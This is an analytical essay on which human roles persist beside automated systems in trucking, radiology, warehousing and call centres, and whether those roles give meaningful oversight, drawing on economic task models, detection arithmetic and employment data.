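# Which human roles persist beside automated systems, and whether they preserve meaningful oversight

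## What is left for people when a machine takes over the main task

When a machine takes over the main task of a job, people often stay to do the work around it. They load the goods, talk to the patient, handle the cases the machine cannot finish, or sign for the result. Employers and regulators tend to treat these people as a safeguard too, assuming that someone who is present will notice when the machine goes wrong. How far that assumption holds depends on what each person can see and do, which differs a lot between a truck cab, a radiology department, a warehouse and a call centre.

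In April 2025 Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving systems for heavy trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. A few weeks later it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which builds the truck. The observer "will not operate the vehicle", wrote Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*; the software does all the driving, including pulling over when something breaks. This leaves the observer's purpose unclear. A roadside inspection specialist told Overdrive, for *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), that US limits on driving hours apply to a safety driver who is there to step in, but not to an observer who has no interaction with the truck. The limits would therefore depend on what the person is there to do, even if an observer and a safety driver sit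 in the same seat and watch the same road.

### The work that remains

The core task is the activity that defines the job and that the machine has taken over, in this case driving. A residual role is paid work that people still do around a core task after it has been automated. Four kinds of residual role recur across industries.

Care for patients and customers is work in which the other party wants or needs a person. Loading and handling is physical work that the machine is not built to do. For example, Aurora's second-generation trucks need nobody in the cab, but the company sends a member of staff when a tyre blows out (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). Exception handling covers the cases that the machine rejects, flags or gets stuck on. The liability holder is the person or firm that signs for a result and is legally responsible for it.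 Alongside these four roles, someone often monitors the machine at work or approves its output before it takes effect.

In the four industries the roles look roughly like this:

| Role | Trucking | Radiology | Warehousing | Call centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for patients and customers | Dealing with the receiver at the dock | Explaining a finding to a patient | Helping a customer who collects in person | Staying on the line with a distressed caller |
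| Loading and handling | Securing a load, changing a tyre | Positioning a patient in the scanner | Packing awkward or fragile items | Almost none |
| Exception handling | Advising a truck that has stopped at a blocked lane | Reading scans that the software could not classify | Freeing a jammed robot | Taking calls that the software hands over |
| Liability holding | The carrier that answers for the truck | The doctor who signs the report | The firm that answers for site safety | The company that answers for what its software promised |
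| Monitoring or approving | Watching the road from the cab | Confirming a draft report | Watching a robot fleet on a screen | Approving a refund before it goes out |

One person often holds several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who is both the user of a diagnostic tool and its overseer, because they also override its wrong outputs. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to the roles a person holds. Of these roles, only monitoring and approving exist to catch errors. A loader may spot a smoking brake, and a nurse may see that a report does not fit the patient, but employers keep them for other reasons, and their roles could last for decades without adding much oversight.

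### What a person needs in order to catch a failure

Meaningful oversight is a person's ability to notice a machine's failure and change the outcome in time. A person's presence is ceremonial when they are in place, or sign off, but could not in practice catch a failure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction between substantive and symbolic involvement in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

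The ability has several parts, and a person who lacks any one of them is likely to fail. The person needs evidence of the failure in a place where they will see it. A doctor who receives the software's draft report without the scan has nothing to check it against. The person also needs time to act before the harm occurs, and skill, particularly verification capacity, which is the ability to detect a given error without the machine's help. Workers at a child-welfare hotline seem to have had this capacity. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined calls for which the screen had shown a wrong risk score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff took up almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 percent of the rest. The displayed scores were in the same range, so the workers must have used other information, presumably from the caller and the files.

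Authority is the part of oversight that organisations most easily leave out. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a control that makes no real difference, such as a stop button that does not work, a "pseudo-option". Their conditions for effective oversight are causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes attention, so an overseer lacks it if monitoring a fleet of vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, however much power and information the job provides.

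Last, the person needs a reason to use the authority. The EDPS points out that operators may expect trouble if they override a system that later proves right. Pay can also discourage careful checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks a machine's output and earns a fixed amount for each correct result. If the machine errs with probability *p*, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort is at least a constant divided by *p*. When the machine errs a tenth as often, this minimum is ten times higher, because a worker who accepts everything is right nearly every time. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. The model assumes a rational worker who responds only to money, so it probably describes piece-rate data labelling better than hospital work, but a salary doesn't remove the problem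 that workers gain little by checking a machine that is rarely wrong.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective exactly when morally responsible and well-intentioned. If they are right, the signature of a liability holder without power or knowledge may settle who pays while leaving nobody who could have prevented the harm. People in that position appear to sense what they lack. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

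### Meaningful human control

The standard also comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had said in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied a philosophical account. It starts from the observation that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person in the loop can do nothing except press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The account has two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

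Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but does so by the snow in the background. It would label a husky in the snow a wolf, so its perfect record on the test pictures did not show that it tracked the animal.

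The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. A trucking company would be in much the same position if it bought driverless trucks from engineers who understood them, and took responsibility for the trucks without understanding them itself.

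Neither condition requires a person in the cab. Control can be far from the action in space and time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep an automated vehicle under control even if it cannot cope with cyclists. A truck might pass their test with nobody aboard or fail it with an observer in the driver's seat. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to AI agents that take many small actions in a row. They argue that approving each action would defeat the point of delegating, so people should set the rules and the conditions for escalation beforehand and inspect the results afterwards.

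Meaningful human control is a serious alternative to watching and approving, but it is hard to measure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes a lack of methods that directly evaluate whether drivers and automated driving systems interact in a way that supports such control. It tries to fill this gap in a driving simulator by combining drivers' behaviour with their own sense of control. A count of errors caught is easier to use for comparing a radiologist with a call-centre supervisor.

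### Added detection

Added detection is the share of the machine's errors that a human catches and that would otherwise have passed. It excludes errors that a second program or a later check would have stopped.

In this invented example, a machine decides a million cases and gets one in a thousand wrong, leaving 1,000 errors and 999,000 correct results. A person then reviews every case. Reviewers also overturn some correct results by mistake, and the two right-hand columns show the total number of wrong results after review if this happens to one in 10,000 correct results or one in 1,000.

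| Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Wrong results left, 1 in 10,000 overturned | Wrong results left, 1 in 1,000 overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 300 | 400 | 1,299 |
| 40% | 400 | 600 | 700 | 1,599 |
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,949 |

Without any reviewer there would be 1,000 wrong results. Even the best reviewer in the table therefore increases the number of errors by overturning one correct result in a thousand, and the worst does so by overturning one in ten thousand. If *p* is the machine's error rate, *q* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct results overturned, the final error rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Yin and colleagues omit *f*, so accuracy in their formula is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*) and a reviewer can never add errors. The three reviewers would then reach 99.97, 99.94 and 99.905 percent, so they would barely differ in overall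 accuracy.

The count gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are often not equally bad. Recalling a healthy patient for a second scan does far less harm than missing a cancer. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrongly overturned result, the 70 percent reviewer is well worth having even at one in a thousand.

In medicine, the two abilities involved are called sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. If the reviewer is the test and machine errors are the disease, *q* is the sensitivity and 1 − *f* is the specificity. The 70 percent reviewer needs a specificity above roughly 99.93 percent to reduce the total number of mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) also treats oversight as a detection problem. *The Responsibility Quantification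 (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models the human and the machine as each having their own ability to tell a target from noise and their own threshold for reporting one. A reviewer who raises the threshold overturns fewer correct results but also catches fewer errors, so improving both requires a better ability to tell errors from correct results.

Real reviewers can have much lower specificity than the example assumes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the million invented cases would catch 440 errors and challenge 99,900 correct results, though they would presumably object less often if errors were that rare. The experts also seldom acted on their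 doubts. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI output was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. Noticing an error did not reliably lead them to change the outcome, and added detection in the full sense requires both.

### Flagged and silent failures

All 1,000 errors in the example are silent failures, which the machine does not flag, so nothing prompts a person to look. When a failure is flagged, a person takes over, for example after a truck stops and sends an alert or software marks a scan as unreadable. Exception handling covers only flagged failures, so a company could resolve every case that reaches its exception desk and still have an added detection of zero.

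How much this matters depends on how well the machine detects the cases it cannot handle. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a common mistake about oversight, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to pass the case on. Its examples include the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Better flagging helps only with errors that the system can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments, varied the chance that AI flags a detectable error from 60 to 100 percent. Even at 100 percent, some types of error remained undetectable to the AI, and only ordinary review of unflagged cases could find them.

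In ordinary review, people who work with a reliable machine may miss problems it does not flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) calls these omission and commission errors, the two forms of automation bias. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a more accurate machine's errors can be harder to find because there are fewer of them.

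### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether a role lasts and whether the person in it catches errors are separate questions, and few sources answer both. Economic models show which roles would survive under stated assumptions about costs and demand, but not whether those assumptions hold. Employment counts and time-use surveys record how many people do a job and how they spend the day, but they don't distinguish a radiologist who checks each result carefully from one who just clicks "accept". These data may also lag behind changes in work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that the case for moving people towards verification and oversight has support in experiments but so far very little in labour-market data.

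Experiments measure added detection most directly, because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong, but their conditions are less realistic. *EduPanel* compares 312 ratings of planted errors with 960 ratings of correct outputs, a far higher error rate than most working systems would have. Participants in a study may also pay closer attention than staff at the end of a shift. Trials use real cases at their real frequency, but many compare a person working with a machine against a person working alone. Without a machine-only group, these trials can't isolate what the person added.

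Observing systems in service shows what people do when nobody has planted a failure to test them. It captures flagged failures well because they leave a record, but silent failures may surface months later or never. Accident and court records reveal silent failures in detail, sometimes through sworn testimony, and show who bore the consequences. They cover only cases in which oversight had already failed, so they cannot show how often someone stepped in and no accident followed. Reviews of rules establish where the law requires a person and what formal powers that person must have.

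## Economic models of why some human work survives automation

Economists usually study automation by dividing a job into tasks and asking whether people or machines do each one most cheaply. *Tasks at Work* (2024) uses the example of a smartphone, which craft workers, people with computerised equipment or robots could each assemble. The best-known version of this task model, by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, separates two effects, which the economist Joshua Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In displacement, machines take over tasks that people used to do, and in reinstatement, innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In trucking, for example, machines take over the driving, and the company may hire people to advise trucks that have stopped at a blocked lane. Automation also cuts costs, and Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, weighs this productivity effect,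 which can be larger or smaller, against the work that displaced people lose.

Many forecasts simplify the model further by adding up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. This assumes that automating one task does not affect how well a person does the others, which is probably wrong for most jobs.

### When task qualities multiply

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production as a series of steps in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied the model to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

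*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. The economist Alex Imas sets out the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A job has *n* tasks, and the worker has *h* hours. The quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it, where *a* is the worker's productivity. The output of the job is the product of all the qualities. Output is highest when the worker divides the time evenly, which gives (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over *k* tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

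Suppose a job has two tasks, the person has one day, and *a* equals 1. A person who spends half the day on each task produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine of quality 0.4 takes over one task, the person can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises by 60 percent to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, although the machine is worse at its task than the person was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Any machine of quality above 0.25 would raise output here. In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one needs only 39 percent of the person's former quality to keep output from falling. If machines take over nine, each needs 77 percent, because less human work remains to benefit from the extra time.

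The focus mechanism also makes the last human task harder to automate. A second machine of quality 0.4 would cut output from 0.4 to 0.16, so the firm would install it only if it saved more in wages than the lost output was worth. Before any automation, the second machine would have replaced work of quality 0.5, but now it would replace work of quality 1 because the worker gives the remaining task their full attention.

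Adoption can be abrupt for a related reason. In an invented job with three tasks, machines have a quality of 0.5 and each rents for 0.1 units of output. Without machines, the job yields about 0.037. One machine raises output to 0.125 but leaves only 0.025 after rent, which is less than the job yields without machines. Two machines raise output to 0.25 and leave 0.05. The firm therefore automates two tasks or none, and a small fall in rent or rise in quality can greatly change the person's daily work.

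### Where the freed time goes

All of this depends on workers spending the freed time on the remaining task, but an employer can raise their caseload instead. The table continues the two-task example with a machine of quality 0.4.

| Arrangement | Quality of the person's remaining task | Result per case |
|---|---|---|
| No machine, one case a day | 0.5 on each of two tasks | 0.25 |
| Machine, one case a day | 1 | 0.4 |
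| Machine, one case a day, a fifth of the day spent on something else | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Machine, 1.6 cases a day | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Machine, two cases a day | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the caseload rises by 60 percent, the gain per case disappears. If it doubles, each customer or patient gets a worse result than before automation. Total quality across the two cases is still 0.4, so an employer who values total quality has no reason to prefer one case to two, while an employer who earns a fee per case will prefer two.

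Workers may also use the time they save for leisure. In survey evidence from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time that users saved let them raise the share of working time they spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Workers who choose how to divide their hours may also favour the tasks they like, which probably do not include checking a reliable machine. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, shows that an hourly contract with a paid minimum time for each task cannot stop people from spending more than the minimum on the tasks they find attractive.

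The basic O-ring model leaves out checking, because the worker spends no time on an automated task and the machine's quality is fixed. Suppose the worker could improve the machine's work by checking it. Spending a fifth of the day on this would cut the quality of the remaining task to 0.8, so checking would have to raise the quality of the machine's task from 0.4 to at least 0.5 to break even. A better machine justifies less checking. If quality cannot exceed 1 and the machine already reaches 0.95, even perfect checking is worth at most a twentieth of the day. That limit may be sensible when all errors do equal harm, but it leaves very little time to catch a rare error that does great harm.

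Automation can also save less labor than the share of automated cases suggests. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which examines automated governance reviews, points out that a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much work the exceptions take. If software clears 90 percent of cases but the other 10 percent used to take 40 percent of staff hours, it can save at most 60 percent of the hours. Exception handling could then support more jobs than its share of cases implies.

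### Demand and the number of tasks

Higher output per worker does not guarantee more work. Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and demand grows more than in proportion, the firm hires more workers.

The number of tasks in a job also affects how much a firm gains by automating one of them. Suppose that automating a task costs $10 million. A firm that automates one task of twenty still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, but a firm that automates the last remaining task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, whose jobs combine at least seven or eight tasks. On long-haul routes, other people already do much of the loading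 and logistics, so little of the driver's job would remain if driving were automated. Work around the truck, such as changing tyres and freeing stuck vehicles, could still grow, but it would not necessarily go to former drivers.

Such forecasts are only as accurate as the list of tasks they use. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that the radiology workforce was growing even though no one had identified a task that radiologists do better than AI. Narayanan suspected that people find it plausible to reduce a job to tasks mainly when the job is someone else's. The objection is strong because an unlisted task can keep a person employed. But that possibility also makes the task approach hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the list was missing a task.

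### The expertise that remains

The wage for the remaining work, and who can do it, depend on which tasks automation removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that each worker in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks, so people without the expertise for the most demanding one are excluded. Removing the easy tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, so fewer people qualify and wages rise, whereas removing the hard tasks allows more people to enter and wages fall.

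Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept problem-solving that needs specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks kept counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Proofreaders, whose job is to catch errors, resemble the accounting clerks. Their employment fell by 43 percent between 2000 and 2018, and their relative wages rose by 15 percent between 1980 and 2018.

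To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialised its words were, so "makes beds" scored very low. Wages rose where the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose, and employment tended to fall. Vocabulary is a crude measure of skill, though the scores predict pay even among occupations with similar education. Another possible explanation for the falling employment is that productive accounting clerks met all the demand for their work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility but exclude it from their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

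In the model, once a machine does a task, employers no longer need the expertise for it. This is a problem for oversight because checking the machine's work often takes the same expertise. A company that hires an attendant to secure loads on an automated truck has no commercial reason to require someone who can also judge whether the truck is braking too late, and without that requirement it can pay less and choose from more applicants. A hospital that automates scan reading still has a reason to employ people who can check the results, as long as explaining a finding to a surgeon takes much the same knowledge as reading the scan. Even then, those people may lose the skill if they stop using it.

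### Chains of automated steps

Firms also choose where in a process a person checks the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the three middle steps as one chain, passing its output from each step to the next, while the person checks only the draft report. Fetching the data and building the analysis are then "beneath the awareness" of the worker.

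Chaining AI steps saves time because it requires fewer checks. Suppose a person takes an hour to prompt and check one AI attempt, whether it covers one step or all three, and the AI succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. If the person manages the three steps separately, repeating each until it succeeds, the expected time is 3 × 1/0.9, or about 3.3 hours. If the AI runs the steps as a chain, all three succeed in 72.9 percent of attempts, so the expected time is 1/0.729, or about 1.4 hours. The saving can be large enough that a firm gives AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid interrupting the chain.

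This arithmetic assumes that the person recognises every failure. Suppose instead that they catch 70 percent of failures wherever they check, and that later checks never reveal earlier mistakes. Separate checks would then leave about 9.4 percent of finished reports wrong, and a single check at the end would leave about 10 percent wrong. Removing two of the three checks therefore does little damage if an early mistake is as easy to see in the report as it was where it happened. It may be harder to see in the report, because a report based on the wrong data can still be well written. If the person catches only 40 percent of failures from the report alone, about 18 percent of the accepted reports are wrong.

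The order of the steps in a job affects how often a person checks AI's work. Demirer and colleagues compare two jobs in which AI always succeeds at half the steps and usually fails at the rest. A person needs five units of time to do a step by hand and one to manage an AI attempt. With ten steps in alternating order, the person does five by hand and checks five AI outputs, which takes 30 units. If the five steps AI does well come first, AI still does the same steps, but the person checks their combined output once and the job takes 26 units. Tutoring resembles the alternating job because preparation is mixed with constant responses to the student, while a lecturer can delegate most of the preparation at once.

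Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps, which fits the model's account of where firms use AI. However, they used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order, and their evidence covers which steps AI performs, not how well anyone checks the result.

### Redrawn jobs

Once a machine takes over part of a job, the employer can combine the remaining tasks in new ways. Gans describes a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance and supervises the software. If AI begins to read the images, the hospital could combine consultation and supervision of the model in one broad clinical job, or it could leave consultation to a senior clinician and hire a specialist to monitor the model.

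*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models when automation splits a job and when it widens it. In the model, a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so adding simple tasks means paying an expert's wage for simple work. But when tasks are split between people, whoever receives the work has to reconstruct what happened before. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and to widen it when operating the machine requires knowledge of the particular case. Protecting an existing bundle of tasks can also save a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

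Splitting the job between a monitoring specialist and a clinician separates two kinds of evidence used in oversight. The specialist could notice that the software's error rate has doubled across a thousand scans, but would have no reason to doubt the report on one patient. The clinician might see that a report doesn't fit the patient without knowing that the software has been failing all week. A broad job gives one person both kinds of evidence, if they have time to look at it.

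### If machines did every task better

Even machines that outperformed people at everything would not necessarily leave people without work. Three limits could preserve some of it.

Comparative advantage can explain why people keep some work that machines do better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or hold 10 conversations, and a person can write 5 reports or hold 4 conversations. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each conversation it holds, while the person gives up only 1.25. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write the reports and the person to hold the conversations. The person's wage may still be too low to live on, and it could fall to almost nothing if machine time became cheap enough.

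Some work may also stay human because people prefer it that way. Chess computers have beaten the best players for decades, but audiences still watch people play. A dying patient may want the company of someone who can share their feelings as well as recognise them. These preferences can change, though, and even patients who strongly prefer a human doctor might choose an automated system if its diagnoses were much more accurate.

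The moral limit applies where people believe that a human ought to do the task, for example because only a human can be morally responsible for sentencing a defendant. On this view, a judge should decide even if a machine would decide better. Moral reasons that do not depend on catching errors are the most likely to last, because the case for keeping a human judge only to catch mistakes weakens as machines improve.

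These theories predict different residual roles:

| Theory | Roles it predicts | Condition for them to last |
|---|---|---|
| Task model | Any of the five, including newly created exception handling | People remain cheaper or better at the task |
| O-ring automation | Care, loading or exception handling, wherever human time limits the quality of the whole | No machine is worth more than a person's full attention |
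| Expertise thresholds | No particular role; fewer, better-paid people in expert exception handling, and more, lower-paid people in simple loading | Demand grows as the service gets cheaper |
| Task chaining | Approving the last output in a chain | None, since the model assumes that a person always does this |
| Job rebundling | Care and monitoring, in one job or two | Depends on the cost of passing work between people |
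| Comparative advantage | Any of the five | Machine time stays scarce |
| Preference for humans | Care | Customers still want a person |
| Moral limits | Liability holding and approving | People object to automation whatever its results |

The conditions in the last column concern costs, demand and beliefs. Only the chaining model requires a person who can recognise a failure, and it assumes the person has that ability. In the two-task example, the person becomes more productive and the firm may well pay more for their time, but they never look at the machine's work, so they add nothing to the detection of failures.

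## Employment counts and time-use surveys in the four industries

Job counts and pay records can test part of these theories. If the work left over after automation is valuable, employers should keep hiring people to do it. Radiology is the best-known test because of a famous forecast of when the job would end.

### Radiologists since the 2016 forecast

In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", as quoted in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Knowable Magazine. US diagnostic radiology programmes instead increased their first- and second-year places from 1,129 in 2022 to 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98 percent of the 2026 places, according to figures in AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. Radiology Business' *Match Day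 2026* (2026) reports that fewer doctors applied in 2026 than in 2025, but applicants still outnumbered places.

Radiologists' pay also rose, to an average of $520,000 in 2025, over 48 percent more than in 2015, apparently before adjusting for inflation. Works in Progress also reports record vacancy rates, though vacancies partly reflect where the jobs are. RT Medical describes an analysis of 20,800 US job postings in which many of the unfilled posts were in regions that radiologists consider undesirable. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* reports that jobs with less desirable hours appeared to pay $45,000 less than daytime jobs, although 77 percent of the listings gave no schedule. That gap, if real, is harder to reconcile with a general shortage.

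Counts of practising radiologists differ, but all show growth. The American College of Radiology reports an increase of 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023, while AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 12 percent from 2010 to 2025, barely ahead of population growth. The share of radiologists who leave the workforce each year also rose, from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. A federal projection from December 2025 puts the supply of radiologists at 90 percent of demand in 2038. The College's research institute expects that by 2055 the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9 percent, if they keep leaving at the rate seen since the pandemic, and that imaging will grow by between 17 percent for MRI and 25 percent for CT.

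Much of this demand is unrelated to how well software reads scans. According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and emergency doctors order scans to save time or to protect themselves from lawsuits. Faster reading may itself create demand. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. American hospitals made the same switch in the early 2000s, and scans per insured patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. According to Works in Progress, no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch.

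Demand is less certain to keep pace with the labour that AI saves. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) estimated task by task that AI would cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Langlotz concluded that growing scan volumes would probably more than offset the cut, but did not model volumes explicitly. If each scan takes a third less time, volume has to grow by about half to keep total hours level. The number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is equivalent to about 40 percent growth in five years. At that rate, hours would fall by around 5 percent in the central case. However, Langlotz regards the estimated savings as the upper end of what is likely, since hospitals will adopt the tools in stages, so job losses are still not the obvious prediction.

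### How much of the day goes on reading scans

A popular explanation for the growth is that radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. The figure comes from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013), for which a trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in and around Vancouver. The observer recorded about 154 hours over 20 working days in late 2012, all on day shifts, according to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013). Interpretation took 36.4 percent of the time, planning scans 12.7 percent and personal time 7.1 percent. The other 43.8 percent included teaching, meetings, image-guided procedures and consultations with other doctors.

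The share of radiologists' time spent interpreting images depends on what counts as the working day. Few people who ask whether AI could replace radiologists mean to include lunch breaks, and software that reads images cannot perform procedures such as guiding a needle. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* reports that procedures take up 10.9 percent of the total, so the share can be recalculated to account for them.

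| Time included | Share spent interpreting images |
|---|---|
| Whole observed day | 36.4% |
| Day without personal time | 39.2% |
| Clinical duties only (87.7% of the day) | 41.5% |
| Clinical duties without image-guided procedures | 47.4% |

One reader of the Works in Progress article also wanted to exclude teaching, and calculated that talking to colleagues took 17.8 percent of the time. If the categories do not overlap, reading would take about 54 percent of a day made up only of reading, planning scans and those conversations. The 36 percent figure is accurate for the day Dhanoa and colleagues observed, but it understates how much of an ordinary diagnostic radiologist's work a machine could take over.

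Other estimates of how radiologists spend their time vary widely. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) suggests that a typical British diagnostic radiologist may spend only 40 percent of planned time on reporting and 10 to 20 percent on procedures. Observers logged 61 hours at a children's hospital in Ohio and found that reading took a little over half the time, according to Radiology Business. Langlotz averaged the Vancouver results with those of a study centred on a single neuroradiology trainee and got 66.7 percent, but this figure includes time spent performing procedures. These estimates are a poor guide to radiologists who read scans from home all day, who presumably spend far more time on images.

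Radiologists spend less of their non-reading time on patient care than popular accounts suggest. In Langlotz's averages, they spend 0.2 percent of their total time communicating with patients and 10.9 percent communicating with technologists, nurses and other doctors. Some of their non-reading work also doesn't require a radiologist. At an Australian practice with more than 60 radiologists, one administrative assistant took over nearly 680 hours of these tasks in a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours*. That is only about 11 hours per radiologist, but it shows that tasks that aren't automated can still move to other staff. The O-ring argument that freed time makes the remaining work more valuable applies to radiologists only if they keep that work.

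### Truck drivers' other duties

*Truck-Driving Jobs* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2020) is the standard reply to predictions of mass unemployment in trucking. Gittleman and Monaco argue that commentators overcount truck drivers because they misread the federal occupation codes, that drivers do work besides driving that will stay in demand, and that technical requirements and regulation will limit what automated trucks can do. A publisher's summary, *New study suggests automation will not wipe out truck-driving jobs* (2019), adds that long-haul work is easier to automate but accounts for a minority of the jobs.

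The share of truck drivers who are long-haul depends on who counts as a truck driver. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* reports 2,235,100 heavy-truck drivers in 2024 and describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul. A wider count that includes local delivery would make the long-haul share smaller. The definition matters because the Bureau's projection of 4 percent more heavy-truck drivers by 2034 covers the group whose core task is easiest to automate.

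These drivers also secure cargo, inspect trailers before and after each trip, report defects and log their hours. Some load and unload, and drivers who own their trucks also have to find customers. The Bureau lists these duties without saying how long each takes. Federal rules allow at most 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working period, so a driver who works the full 14 hours spends at least three not driving. The legal limit does not show how those three hours divide between waiting at a dock, loading and paperwork. A long-haul driver on a shorter shift could spend nearly all of it driving. Local delivery drivers make more stops, so they probably spend a larger share of the day handling goods. Payroll records are little help in measuring time per task, because employers usually pay heavy-truck drivers by the mile, plus bonuses.

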